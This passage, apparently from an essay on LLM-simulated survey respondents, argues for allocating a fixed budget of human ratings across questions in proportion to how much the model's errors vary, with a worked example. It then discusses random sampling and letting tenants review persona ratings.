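A good reply to the objection is to use persona ratings to decide where human raters are needed most. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) considers a firm that can get a model's predictions for every survey question but can afford only a fixed number of human answers. The model may predict well who would pay $4 more for an oat-milk latte, but predict the same answer for nearly everyone on banning gas stoves. The firm should then ask more people about gas stoves than about lattes.

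The number of people the firm should ask depends on how much the model's errors vary from person to person, rather than on how accurate the model is. A few human answers are enough to measure the error if the model is always exactly one point too high, but the firm needs many if the model is right on average and its errors vary widely. With n answers to a question, the variance of the average correction is s²/n, where s is the standard deviation of the model's errors on that question. For a fixed total number of answers, the combined variance across questions is lowest when each question's n is proportional to its s.

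Suppose a company can afford 400 human ratings for two kinds of question, and s is 0.5 for one and 1.5 for the other. It should collect 100 ratings for the first kind and 300 for the second, which gives a combined variance of 0.25/100 + 2.25/300 = 0.010. Splitting the 400 ratings evenly gives 0.0125, and the company would need 500 evenly split ratings to get down to 0.010.

The company doesn't know s before it has asked anyone. It could run a small pilot, or look for questions on which different personas disagree. Relying only on disagreement among personas is risky, because flattening can make them agree on questions that divide real people. The company should therefore collect some of its human ratings for questions and users chosen at random.

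Choosing raters deliberately also makes the correction more reliable. If the company draws raters from its actual users and sets each person's chance of selection, it knows the weights and doesn't have to estimate them. As long as the people it selects respond, the corrected estimate is unbiased however bad the persona ratings are. Within the same budget, the company can also recruit more tenants where the personas represent them worst.

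This brings real tenants back into the process, but they are still answering the company's questions. Agnew and colleagues recommend involving participants in setting the agenda, then letting them check whether their simulated substitutes represent their views and seek redress if they don't. The company could pay a group of tenants to review the persona ratings, reject those they find wrong and suggest questions the company missed. It could also ask them whether they want to be simulated.
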